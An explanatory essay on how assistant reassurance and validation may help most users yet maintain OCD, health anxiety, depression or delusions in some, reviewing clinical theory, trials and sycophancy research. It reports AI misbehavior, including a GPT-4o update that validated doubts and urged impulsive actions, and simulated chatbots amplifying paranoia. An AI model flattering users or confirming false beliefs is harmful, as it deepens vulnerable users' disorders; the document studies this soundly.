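# When the Same Assistant Behavior Helps One User and Harms Another

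## How a behavior's effect can depend on the user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models trained to hold conversations. The training makes many of them warm, agreeable and quick to reassure, and many people like them that way. Clinical psychologists have long warned that the same behavior from relatives and friends can prolong certain mental disorders. If this is also true of assistants, the same behavior could help most users and harm some, and a developer who looks only at average outcomes might not notice the harm.

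Suppose two users send an assistant the same message: "I keep worrying that I left the stove on, is it fine?" The assistant kindly replies that the stove is almost certainly off and that nearly everyone has this worry now and then. The first user, who had a passing thought on the train, reads the reply and goes back to a book. The second user has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts cause distress and the person performs repeated acts, called compulsions, to relieve it. This user is asking such a question for the tenth time today. The reply relieves the second user too, but the relief fades, the doubt returns, and, according to the clinical account, the habit of asking grows stronger.

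Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, distinguish reassurance seeking in OCD from ordinary support seeking by its purpose, which is to settle a doubt raised by an intrusive thought. They add that family members tire of answering, while a chatbot can go on without limit. They also note that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI weakens the learning on which OCD treatment depends, so the stove case is still a hypothesis, though there are good clinical reasons for it.

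The two messages can be identical. An assistant may be able to see the repetition if all ten questions are in one conversation, but if the person starts a new chat each time, the assistant may have only the same twelve words to judge from.

### Dispositions, states and sycophancy

A disposition is a tendency, such as warmth, validation or reassurance, that an assistant acquires in training and shows across conversations. A user state is the condition a person is in during a conversation, such as compulsive doubt, mania or ordinary worry. It can change from day to day and is not the same as a diagnosis. Someone with OCD who asks for help drafting an email is not seeking reassurance at that moment, and Zaboski and colleagues allow that a patient may use AI in a heavily compulsive way and still find it useful for other tasks.

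Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests, but researchers disagree about how broadly to define it. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tendency to agree with users' views and validate them, with no further condition. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, because valid claims deserve agreement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions, which warmth alone does not meet: the user gives a cue, the response shifts toward it, and the shift makes the response less accurate, less calibrated or less likely to include a needed correction.

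Whether reassurance about the stove counts as sycophantic depends on the definition. If the stove is off, "almost certainly off" is true and suitably hedged, so it isn't sycophantic under either of the stricter definitions, even the tenth time the user asks. It may still harm a person with OCD, but only the clause about the user's interests covers that harm, and applying that clause requires knowing something about the user.

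Emotional validation should also be distinguished from belief validation. The first acknowledges that a person's feeling is real and understandable, and the second confirms that their interpretation of events is correct. Clinicians generally keep them apart. *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters* defines validation as understanding and acceptance of someone's inner experience, distinct from agreement or approval. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a user who writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The recommended response acknowledges that the user is scared and under stress, then states that no aircraft or outside force can do this.

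Users may find it harder to separate support from agreement. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports in which families said that a person losing touch with reality took ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence that the assistant agreed with them. Observers also have some trouble with this distinction. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read conversations and rated the chatbot, and ratings of sycophancy and empathy tended to rise together.

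### Where the dispositions come from

An assistant gets these dispositions largely in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Engineers first tune the model on examples of good responses. The model then writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. A common signal is the score of a reward model, which developers fit to human comparisons of responses. If raters tend to pick reassuring responses, those responses score higher and the assistant becomes more reassuring, even with users no rater had in mind. Dohnány and colleagues attribute this to the raters' own biases, since validation feels good to them. Anderson and colleagues stress that a rater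 judges within a single session and cannot see how the response affects someone over the following weeks.

The comparisons themselves seem to favor agreeable responses only modestly. In three datasets of human preferences, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where agreement was appropriate. This somewhat eases the concern about flattery, but it does less for the stove example, because reassuring someone about a stove that is off looks like appropriate agreement to a rater.

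### Same effect, different size, opposite sign

Reassurance might help all users equally, help some more than others, or help some and harm others. Statisticians call a difference only in the size of an effect a quantitative interaction, and a reversal in its direction a qualitative interaction. ACRP's *Treatment Contrast Interaction* gives both definitions, from the glossary of a guideline on clinical trials.

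Something can help one person more than another without harming either, though the difference is easy to mistake for harm. Tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, helps patients whose early tumors have oestrogen receptors more than patients whose tumors lack them, but *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* reports a benefit in both groups. The benefit of emotional validation can also depend on the person and the emotion. In *The who and what of validation*, Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) gave 126 students a questionnaire on how well they regulate emotion, played them a story about rejection, and then showed them a message saying that 90 percent of others had reported the same main emotion. Students with poorer regulation gained more positive feeling from the message than other students did if they felt shame or sadness, but less if they felt fear.

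The word "qualitative" sometimes covers more than a reversal. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* applies it where a treatment helps one group and has no effect in another. A behavior that helps users in one state and does nothing for users in another has not reversed its effect. User-conditional harm, meaning harm that a response does to some users and not to others, is not always a reversal either, because the users who aren't harmed may get no benefit.

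The size of an effect also depends on how it is measured, while its direction often does not. Suppose a kind of reply cuts the chance of a sleepless night from 20 to 10 percent in one group of users and from 4 to 2 percent in another. The effect is five times as large in the first group when measured in percentage points, but the same in both when measured as a ratio. If the reply instead raised the second group's chance from 4 to 6 percent, the effects would go in opposite directions on both measures.

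Whether an effect is positive or negative always depends on what the behavior is compared with. *Quint*, which presents software for finding such subgroups in trials, describes the reversal as treatment A working better than treatment B for some clients and worse for others. For the stove question, the alternative might be a reply that acknowledges the worry and gently declines to settle it. If the alternative were a scolding, the reassuring reply might be better even for the person with OCD.

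### What an average leaves out

Suppose that, compared with that gentler alternative, reassurance is worth +2 to most users and −3 to a share *s* who are in a state of compulsive doubt. The units are arbitrary. The average effect is

2(1 − *s*) − 3*s* = 2 − 5*s*,

which is positive whenever *s* is below 40 percent. At *s* = 5 percent it is +1.75. Among a thousand users, 950 gain 1,900 points between them and 50 lose 150. The same average could arise in quite different ways:

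| How the effect varies | Effect on 950 users | Effect on 50 users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | +1.75 | +1.75 | +1.75 |
| Differs in size | +1.8 | +0.8 | +1.75 |
| Changes sign | +2 | −3 | +1.75 |

A developer who has only the last column cannot tell which row is true, and a larger study of the average would not help. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* makes this point with two groups of equal size that respond in opposite ways, so their average response tends toward zero no matter how good the data are. Unequal groups are worse in one respect, because a result near zero might lead someone to ask why a promising treatment does nothing, while +1.75 looks like success.

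An assistant that reassured the 950 and gave the other 50 the alternative reply would score +1.90 on average, an improvement of only 0.15. An experiment on random users could easily fail to detect that improvement, even though each of the 50 would gain 3 points.

The real share of users whom reassurance harms, *s*, is probably far below 40 percent. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) gives the lifetime prevalence of OCD in the United States as 2.3 percent, and *Untouched* cites a 2012 study in which nearly half of people with OCD sought reassurance from someone. For psychosis and mania, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs in a given week. None of these figures is *s*. If *s* were 0.07 percent, the average would be +1.9965, almost the same as +2. But Dohnány and colleagues report that ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, and 0.07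 percent of them is 490,000 people.

The average also depends on whether one counts users or messages. If the 5 percent ask ten times as often as everyone else, they send about 34 percent of the questions. If the +2 and −3 apply to each answer, the average falls to about +0.28 but stays positive.

Aggregate measures can miss harmful behavior, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It tested an update to its GPT-4o model on a small number of users, and their ratings and other aggregate measures looked favorable. After releasing the update, the company found that the model was validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions, and it began withdrawing the update three days after the release. OpenAI did not report how users in different states of mind fared, so the episode doesn't show whether the same behavior helped some and harmed others.

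### What would show a reversal

Comparing a behavior's effect on two groups of users requires that both groups receive the same behavior. In ordinary use they often don't, because chatbots adapt to the person. Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot. Paranoia in either one's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message. If users in a bad state then fare worse, it may be because they received different replies.

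Researchers must also measure the user's state before the interaction. Otherwise, a chatbot that made people anxious would move them into the anxious group and seem to harm anxious people in particular. Zaboski and colleagues describe a similar problem in trials of OCD treatment, where adjusting for something the treatment changes removes part of the effect being studied. Naming the state in advance also helps. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* treats subgroup differences that nobody predicted as hypotheses, since they are more likely to be chance findings.

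The measured outcome has to be something about the user, such as symptoms, sleep, or how often they ask again the next day. It also has to be measured late enough, because both senders feel better minutes after the stove reply, and an early measurement would record a benefit for both.

Finally, the two effects must have opposite signs, and each must differ from zero by more than chance would explain. A significant test of interaction does not establish this, because it shows only that the effects differ from each other. Random sampling also makes this hard to establish when *s* is small. If *s* is 5 percent, a random sample of 1,000 users would include about 50 in the relevant state, and the estimate for them would be about 4.4 times as uncertain as the estimate for the other 950 (the square root of 19, if outcomes vary equally in both groups). A trial would do better to recruit people in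 that state deliberately.

Clinical theory predicts which users a behavior should help or harm and explains why, but it doesn't measure those effects. Trials of interactions between people can meet all four requirements, but with a relative, therapist or experimenter in place of the assistant. Randomized trials of chatbots can also meet them if investigators assess participants' states at the start and enroll enough people in each state. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), brief exchanges with a sycophantic model left participants less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. These outcomes were measured in people, but a test for reversal would compare them across participant states assessed beforehand.

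Audits replace the person with a simulated user, a language model that plays someone with a given vulnerability. One instruction in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) begins "Act as a user with OCD who repeatedly seeks reassurance". Testers know the user's vulnerability because they chose it, and they can see how the assistant responds, but they can't observe whether the response helps or harms a real person. Matched tests, which change the user and hold everything else fixed, control the comparison more tightly but have the same limitation.

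Chat logs, health records and case reports concern real people, sometimes over months, but nobody has held the assistant's behavior fixed in them, and a reader often has to guess the person's state from what they typed. Most of the 100 Reddit posts on OCD and AI that Barkhuff collected were negative about AI, but one poster reported that asking it for reassurance always ended the spiral. That may be a real benefit, or it may equally be the short relief that, on the clinical account, keeps the person asking.

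Formal analysis and training experiments address whether a reward model that is given no information about the user's state could detect harm from reassurance, and what an assistant learns from that reward model if it can't. They cannot show that reassurance harms anyone.

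## Clinical theory: how short-term relief can keep a disorder going

A maintenance factor keeps a disorder going once it has begun, whatever first caused it. For example, an insect bite starts an itch, and scratching can keep the skin inflamed long after the bite would have healed. Giving up scratching helps the skin recover. Likewise, an assistant could prolong someone's OCD without having helped cause it, and a therapist can treat OCD by changing what maintains it, even if nobody knows the original cause.

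*Understanding and treating obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Salkovskis, 1999) cites research showing that at least 90 percent of people have intrusive thoughts, and that their content is no different from that of obsessions. If nearly everyone sometimes wonders about the stove, that thought alone can't explain why someone with OCD asks about it ten times a day. Salkovskis looks for the explanation in how the person interprets the thought and what they do about it.

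### The reassurance loop

Most people who wonder whether they left the stove on soon forget about it. According to Salkovskis, a person with OCD takes the thought as a sign that they may be responsible for harm, meaning they have decisive power to cause or prevent something terrible. This interpretation distresses them and makes them feel they must act. It also makes them more alert to similar thoughts, which then come more often.

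One way to act is to ask somebody for reassurance. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, define excessive reassurance seeking as approaching someone who seems to have information about a threat, to feel more certain of being safe. They interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety, a persistent fear of being ill. Of the ten with OCD, six said they needed certainty and seven said they wanted to spread the responsibility. When one woman was unsure whether she had turned off the bathroom taps, she would call someone in to look at a tap that was supposedly "doing something really weird". That person was then the last to have looked at the taps, so it wouldn't be her fault if they were on. A relative or an assistant might not recognize such an indirect request for reassurance.

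All ten people with OCD said that reassurance usually made them feel better, and one described it as having a weight taken off. Psychologists use the term negative reinforcement when a person becomes more likely to repeat an action because it ended something unpleasant. Here, the relief makes the urge to ask a little stronger the next time the doubt comes.

The distress would probably have faded anyway. In a 1976 experiment recounted by Salkovskis, Jack Rachman and colleagues put 12 people with checking compulsions in situations that made them want to check. Checking reduced their anxiety immediately, but their anxiety fell by a similar amount over the course of an hour when the experimenters asked them not to check. Someone who always asks for reassurance straight away never finds this out. The experiment helped establish exposure and response prevention (ERP), a treatment in which patients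 face what triggers their fear and refrain from the compulsion. In the 1950s, many clinicians had believed that interrupting a ritual could cause psychosis.

The person also misses a chance to learn that the feared event wouldn't have happened. Salkovskis (1991), in *The Importance of Behaviour in the Maintenance of Anxiety and Panic*, calls the things people do to prevent a feared disaster "safety-seeking behavior". When the disaster doesn't happen, they can credit the behavior. *Cognition-behaviour links in the persistence of panic*, by Salkovskis, Clark and Gelder, uses this idea to explain why people who mistake panic for a heart attack can survive many attacks and still expect the next one to kill them. Someone who sits down whenever their heart races may conclude that sitting down saved them. In the stove case, the person may conclude that asking kept the house safe, or that they couldn't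 have got through the evening without an answer.

The doubt then comes back. Both groups of patients told Halldorsson and Salkovskis that the relief was usually short-lived. One patient with health anxiety would leave the consulting room relieved, think of something else to ask the doctor, and plan another appointment.

Rachman (2002), in *A cognitive theory of compulsive checking*, adds a reason why repeated checking could make the doubt worse. In this theory, people check harder and longer when they feel more responsible and expect harm to be more likely and more serious. Checking then increases their sense of responsibility and the perceived probability of harm, and reduces their confidence in their memory. The threat also has no certain end, since a stove that was off an hour ago could be on now.

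The evidence for this last mechanism is mixed. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003), healthy volunteers repeatedly checked a virtual gas stove. Their memories of it remained accurate but became less vivid, and the volunteers trusted those memories less. In *To check or not to check* (2005), 44 students and 20 people with OCD checked things in their own homes, and the results were the opposite of what Rachman predicted. After checking, participants felt less responsible, thought harm less likely and trusted their memories more, whether they had checked once or repeatedly. The reassurance loop could work without Rachman's mechanism, because negative reinforcement and the missed learning may be enough to bring the person back.

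On the clinical account, a true answer can maintain the disorder just as a false one can. Salkovskis writes that disputing the truth of an obsession has no therapeutic value, and compares reassurance to helping someone who washes compulsively to wash enough. Therapists instead offer a different explanation of the whole problem. For example, a patient who fears being dangerous considers whether they might be a safe person who worries a lot about being dangerous, and then tests which explanation fits better.

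For a person in an ordinary state, the theory predicts no such harm. They ask because they want to know, they believe the answer, and they have no exaggerated fear for the answer to keep alive. Karr, a psychologist who treats OCD, writes that reassurance can reduce distress, make people feel connected and help them move on. Together, these predictions imply that the same reassurance can help one person and harm another. The theory explains the harm in much more detail than the benefit because clinicians built it to explain their patients. The virtual stove experiment also suggests that repetition can produce some doubt in healthy people, so the harm may depend on how often someone asks as well as on their state.

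The loop explains health anxiety less well. Salkovskis and Warwick (1986), in *Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance*, proposed that seeking reassurance and checking one's body maintain the condition. They reported that the effects of medical reassurance in two patients were consistent with this proposal, and that a treatment designed to eliminate reassurance worked quickly. But only half of the ten health-anxious people whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed felt any better after reassurance, which is hard to explain if relief drives the asking. Occasional relief might be enough to sustain the habit, as occasional wins sustain gambling. Or the missed learning may matter more than the relief in these patients.

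### Relatives, partners and friends

Family members often go beyond answering questions, for example by joining in a ritual or taking a detour so that an anxious child doesn't have to pass a dog. Clinicians call this accommodation. The detour relieves the child, who asks for it again and never learns that the dog would have done nothing. It also relieves the parent, because the child stops crying, so both have a reason to repeat it.

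Zaboski and colleagues report that when relatives take part in this way, symptoms often worsen and treatment often works less well. The theory predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if people with more severe symptoms demanded more accommodation. Karr recommends a program called SPACE, in which parents reduce accommodation and make more supportive statements. For a child who has no anxiety disorder, an occasional detour to avoid a dog should do no lasting harm, because the child will meet many other dogs.

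People with depression often seek reassurance that others care about them. Karr gives the example of someone who keeps asking a partner "Do you still love me?" and scrutinizes every response. In the psychologist Thomas Joiner's account, which builds on earlier work by James Coyne, the depressed person doubts the answer is sincere and asks again. The partner eventually becomes irritated and pulls away, and this rejection deepens the depression. Someone who isn't depressed can believe the first answer, and the exchange may bring the couple closer.

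In Joiner's mechanism, much of the harm comes from the other person running out of patience. A chatbot doesn't get irritated or leave, so it could be less harmful than a partner for someone with depression, even though the same patience makes it worse than a relative for someone with OCD. It might not help the person with depression much, though, because someone who doubts a spouse's sincerity has more reason to doubt a chatbot's.

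Sympathetic listening may also maintain distress. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination for conversations in which friends repeatedly discuss a problem, speculate about it and dwell on how bad it feels. Friends who do this tend to be closer, but they also tend to have more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Each sympathetic question keeps attention on the problem and leaves less time for solving it or doing something else. Neither friend may notice anything wrong, because the conversations are rewarding, largely through the closeness they bring.

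Telling a friend about a bad day should help someone in an ordinary state. Whether it becomes harmful seems to depend at least as much on how long and how often the friends talk as on the state they begin in. A chatbot that ends every reply with another question about the user's feelings could keep such a conversation going long after a friend would have gone to bed.

### Agreement with delusions and manic plans

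Unlike reassurance, which prolongs a fear by denying it, agreement may prolong a delusion by confirming it. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on very little evidence, perhaps because they give new information too much weight relative to what they already believed. A chatbot's reply depends heavily on what the user typed, but to these users its agreement looks like new information from a knowledgeable outsider. The user then states the belief more firmly, and the chatbot's next reply, which is based partly on that statement, goes further. Dohnány and colleagues compare this to *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

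Dohnány and colleagues simulated conversations that start with a worker whose team did not invite them to lunch. Over 300 conversations, a one-point increase in the chatbot's paranoia, on a ten-point scale, predicted an increase of about 0.37 points in the user's next message, and a one-point increase in the user's paranoia predicted an increase of about 0.45 points in the chatbot's. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six personas, some designed to reinforce paranoia, and another copy of the same language model played the user. The result shows that two models can make each other's text more paranoid, but it is weak evidence about what would happen to a person's beliefs. The researchers also call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

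They say less about mania, although two of them report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. Their reasoning extends fairly naturally to manic patients. People in a manic state often feel unusually confident, sleep little and take large risks. If someone in this state describes a business plan at four in the morning, an enthusiastic reply could keep them awake and encourage them to spend their savings. The same reply might give a hesitant person the confidence to start a sensible business, so encouragement could plausibly help one user and harm another.

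Confirming a false belief is a weaker candidate for a behavior that helps one user and harms another. Dohnány and colleagues expect belief amplification to affect the general population too, only more subtly. A user in an ordinary state who wrongly suspects a colleague of plotting against them may have friends who disagree and may soon drop the idea, but the chatbot's agreement gives them little beyond a temporary feeling of support. If agreement leaves most users slightly more mistaken and a few much more so, it harms both groups to different degrees.

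### The dispute over safety behaviors

If safety behaviors prevent people from learning that they are safe, therapists should presumably have patients give them up. Therapists using ERP have often done so, and have often asked relatives to stop giving reassurance at the same time. But in 2008 Rachman, whose experiment helped to establish ERP, proposed with Adam Radomsky and Roz Shafran that careful use of safety behaviors, especially early in treatment, could help patients without preventing them from learning.

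Their argument is partly practical, because exposure is frightening and some patients refuse it or drop out. A person who fears contamination might agree to touch a bin while wearing gloves, then stay near it longer and feel more in control than if the therapist had insisted on bare hands. The therapist would withdraw the gloves later. They also questioned whether safety behaviors always block learning, since a patient who gets closer to the bin than before may still discover that nothing terrible happens.

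The reply draws on inhibitory learning, a newer account of how exposure works that Zaboski and colleagues describe. In this account, exposure creates a new association between the bin and safety, which competes with the old association between the bin and danger but doesn't erase it. The new learning depends on the difference between what the patient expected and what happened. Gloves reduce that difference, because the patient never expected disaster while wearing them. The patient may learn only that bins are safe with gloves on, and taking the gloves away later could be as hard as starting without them.

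Both sides accept that patients must eventually do without the aid. They disagree about whether it reduces what patients learn in the meantime, and whether any loss outweighs the benefit of more patients starting treatment and staying in it. The answer could well differ between aids. A patient wearing gloves can still learn something from being near the bin, whereas a patient who is confidently told that the stove is off loses the uncertainty they were supposed to practice tolerating.

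Stopping reassurance abruptly causes problems of its own. Patients with OCD told Halldorsson and Salkovskis that they felt angry or abandoned when someone refused to reassure them, and most said they kept asking or found someone else. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare withholding reassurance to turning off the water for someone with a washing compulsion. They suggest helping patients seek support instead, meaning encouragement to cope with the distress without any judgment about whether the threat is real. Causier and Salkovskis note in *Fighting OCD together* that patients tolerate the withdrawal of reassurance poorly. They designed their experiment to provide empirical evidence for replacing reassurance with support, which had been lacking. Some patients may also find support unfamiliar. Seven of the ten people with health anxiety couldn't recall ever seeking support for it, and five of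 them saw no difference between support and reassurance.

An assistant that refused to answer the tenth question would be withdrawing reassurance without a therapist, a plan or the patient's consent. Rachman, Radomsky and Shafran's proposal would not justify continuing to answer either, because it relies on someone to phase the help out. Zaboski and colleagues suggest distinguishing useful help from reassurance by asking how the person knows when to stop. Someone drafting a list of exposure exercises stops when the list is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. Zaboski and colleagues have not yet tested whether this distinguishes real cases reliably.

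### What a chatbot might make worse

Recent models of chatbots and anxiety mostly apply the older mechanisms to a new source of answers. Golden and Aboujaoude published a transdiagnostic model, one that applies across several disorders. *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (Wang, 2026) lists the processes that Golden and Aboujaoude think chatbots can reinforce: intolerance of uncertainty, reassurance seeking, avoidance and a compulsive need to know.

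Elias Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist at Stanford, explained the idea in an interview with Hepburn, *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?* If someone keeps asking their partner whether the stove is off, the partner stops answering after three or four times, and the exchange becomes awkward for both of them. A chatbot conversation doesn't become awkward, so the questions can continue. Aboujaoude calls the resistance that chatbots lack "friction." He also described a patient who used to spend three or four hours planning each business trip, looking for the best route, connection and price. With chatbots, this grew to 10 to 12 hours, long past the point when a travel agent would have stopped suggesting improvements.

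Aboujaoude goes further and suggests that chatbots may cause anxiety symptoms in people who never had them. He argues that once someone gets used to immediate reassurance, nothing slower will calm their next doubt. Showing that chatbots cause anxiety requires different evidence from showing that they keep it going. A clinician who runs an OCD clinic mostly sees people who became ill enough to seek help, and can't easily tell whether a patient's chatbot use came before the anxiety or resulted from it.

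Zaboski and colleagues divide friction into several properties that researchers could measure: how quickly an answer arrives, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how hard it is to get, and how often one can get it. A chatbot may provide less friction than a relative in all these respects. It answers within seconds at any hour, and users can rephrase a question or regenerate a reply until the wording feels right. Zaboski and colleagues compare this to the finding that herring gull chicks peck harder at a large painted beak than at a real parent's beak. Reassurance from a chatbot might be more attractive than reassurance from a person because it is more certain and fits the doubt better.

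Privacy could add to the problem. Karr cites research suggesting that people are more likely to look for reassurance online when they feel ashamed or fear judgment. A person might never tell a relative about some of the obsessions that cause the most shame, such as a fear of being a pedophile, so a chatbot could be their first source of reassurance. The same privacy may help someone who isn't caught in the loop, since they can ask an embarrassing question once and get a sensible answer.

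Some parts of the older theory suggest that a chatbot would be a poor source of reassurance. Many of the interviewed patients with OCD wanted to share responsibility with another person, and they often watched that person's face for signs of doubt. A chatbot has no face to watch. If a user is worried about having left the stove on, it hasn't seen the stove and won't take the blame for a fire. In a follow-up to the 1976 experiment, Rachman and a colleague found in patients' homes that an experimenter's presence largely prevented the discomfort they were trying to provoke, possibly because patients felt the experimenter had taken over some responsibility. Whether a conversation with a chatbot has this effect is unknown. If it doesn't, people with OCD might get less relief from each answer, and either lose interest in asking or ask more often to make up for it.

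Chatbots also differ from one another, and companies change them often. Zaboski and colleagues accept that, if their theory is right, a model that hedges its answers should do less harm. They think the theory applies best to OCD and worst to hair pulling and skin picking, where the relief comes mainly from the act itself and a chatbot can supply little of it.

To make the account testable, they list six predictions, with a result that would count against each:

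- The urge to ask returns sooner after reassurance from a chatbot than after similar reassurance from a person. Equal or longer gaps after the chatbot's answer would count against this.
- Speed, certainty, fit and repeatability explain the effect, whoever or whatever gives the answer. If varying these properties made no difference, the prediction would fail.
- A validating reply, given between a patient's prediction and its outcome, reduces what the patient learns from exposure. It should do no better or worse than a noncommittal reply if the account is wrong.
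- Adding limits on AI reassurance to ERP improves treatment. A trial in which ERP alone did equally well would contradict this.
- AI use helps to explain who improves in ERP, even after researchers account for how well patients followed the treatment. No remaining association would count against it.
- The purpose of someone's AI use predicts their response to treatment better than the amount. Counts of messages or hours that predicted equally well would undermine the case for asking about purpose.

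All six predictions are still hypotheses. The proposed studies would mostly follow people in treatment or people who already seek reassurance, and none would compare people who have OCD with people who don't. Even if all six held, they would show only that chatbot reassurance can harm people in a state of compulsive doubt. Researchers would still have to measure how the same replies affect everyone else.

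## Trials and experiments on reassurance, support and praise between people

Researchers have often measured what happens when doctors, parents or experimenters give the same kind of support to people in different states. In several of these studies, the support did not help the most distressed people, or seemed to harm them. There is much less evidence that it also helped the others, and most of it comes from experiments on praise and self-praise. When other researchers repeated one of the best-known of these experiments, they did not find the same result.

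### Reassurance from doctors

In *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*, Lucock, Morley and colleagues (1997) followed 60 patients whose gastroscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera on a flexible tube) had shown no serious illness. A physician told them there was "nothing seriously wrong". The researchers used a questionnaire to sort the patients into high, medium and low health anxiety. They asked patients how worried they were about their health and how strongly they believed they were ill before the examination, immediately after the reassurance, and a day, a week, a month and a year later.

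Worry and belief in illness dropped sharply after the reassurance. In patients with medium health anxiety, the improvement mostly lasted the year. In those with high health anxiety, worry and belief in illness had risen again by the next day and were still elevated a year later. Patients with low health anxiety worried little throughout.

The relief faded, as the clinical theory predicts, but this isn't evidence that the reassurance did harm. Every patient received it, so nobody knows how worried the highly anxious ones would have been without it. They may have returned to their usual level of worry, in which case the reassurance helped them briefly and had no lasting effect.

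Anxious patients may also hear the same words from a doctor differently. Lucock, White and colleagues (1998) studied 50 patients in *Biased perception and recall of reassurance in medical patients* and found preliminary evidence that people with high health anxiety perceive and remember reassurance as weaker than the doctor believes it was. The difference was still there after a month but not after a year.

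A study of cancer patients provides somewhat better evidence of harm. Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004), in *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, recorded two consultations with each of 95 people in Leeds whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission. The doctors gave some kind of reassurance in 97 percent of the consultations. The researchers separately counted the doctors' unprompted remarks, such as "you look well". Among calmer patients, the number of these remarks had little to do with how anxiety changed by the next appointment. Among the most anxious patients, anxiety fell in those who had heard few such remarks and rose in those who had heard many.

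The study did not assign doctors to reassure some patients more than others, so they may have said "you look well" more often to people who seemed to need it. Stark and colleagues found little relation between a patient's measured anxiety and the number of unprompted remarks, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They had also predicted that reassurance would backfire mainly in patients with high health anxiety, but the effect of unprompted reassurance varied only with general anxiety, not with health anxiety.

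*Headaches*, a set of evidence tables for a clinical guideline, summarizes a 2005 randomized trial by Howard and colleagues that points the other way. At a London hospital, the researchers assigned 150 people with chronic daily headache to either usual care or the offer of an MRI brain scan. None of the patients had a medical reason for a scan other than reassurance. Doctors explained the symptoms to everyone and told them that nothing serious was wrong, so the trial compared verbal reassurance plus the offer of a scan with verbal reassurance alone. The researchers had also identified 66 patients with high scores for anxiety or depression to see whether the scan affected them differently.

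Three months later, the patients offered a scan were less worried about a serious cause (P = 0.004). By one year, the difference had faded. Worry was about 4.5 points lower in the scan group on a 100-point scale, but the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data) ran from 15.3 points lower to 6.3 points higher. Scores for reassurance seeking didn't clearly differ either.

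Over the year, distressed patients offered a scan cost £465 less to treat than distressed patients in usual care (95 percent confidence interval £104 to £1,028). If the extra reassurance had fed the fears of the most distressed patients, they should have come back for more appointments and tests, which would have raised costs. This is a result about costs, however, and Howard and colleagues suggest that family doctors may have changed whom they referred. Only 96 patients returned questionnaires after a year, too few to settle the question about anxiety, and a third of the distressed patients in usual care had scans elsewhere.

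How a doctor reassures a patient also matters. *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms* describes a trial in which Petrie and colleagues told some patients with chest pain, before a heart test, what a normal result would mean. Patients who discussed this with someone scored 42.0 for reassurance afterwards, compared with 39.2 for those who received a pamphlet and 35.8 for those who received neither. The difference lasted at least a month. *Reconceptualizing negative endoscopy as a positive contextual indicator* suggests that relief after a normal endoscopy fades, especially in people who find uncertainty hard to bear, partly because hearing that nothing is seriously wrong doesn't explain the stomach pain. Reassurance might therefore last longer when it includes a good explanation, even in anxious patients, but Petrie's figures don't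 separate patients by how anxious they were.

### Parents who stop accommodating

The best evidence on accommodation comes from testing what happens when parents reduce it. Eli Lebowitz and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to one of two treatments. One group had 12 sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a standard talking treatment. For the other group, the therapist met only the parents, for 12 sessions of SPACE, the program for reducing accommodation. The parents also learned to tell the child that they understood the distress and were confident the child could cope with it.

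The children whose parents received SPACE did about as well as those who received CBT themselves. Medical Xpress' *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020) reports that 87.5 percent of children improved significantly with SPACE and 75.5 percent with CBT. The trial tested whether SPACE was at least roughly as good as CBT, so the gap is not proof that it was better. Accommodation, which includes constant reassurance, fell in both groups but more with SPACE, according to Open Minds' *Entirely Parent-Based Treatment As Effective As Individual CBT For Youth Anxiety Disorder*.

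These children improved without ever meeting the therapist, which supports the clinical view that the behavior of people around an anxious child helps to maintain the anxiety. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from less reassurance, because the parents also learned a new way of being supportive, and the trial had no untreated group to show how many children would have recovered anyway. In *Tele-SPACE*, fifty mothers took part in group sessions by video, and both accommodation and the children's anxiety fell, but there was no comparison group. Neither study included children without a disorder, for whom the same accommodation might be harmless or even pleasant.

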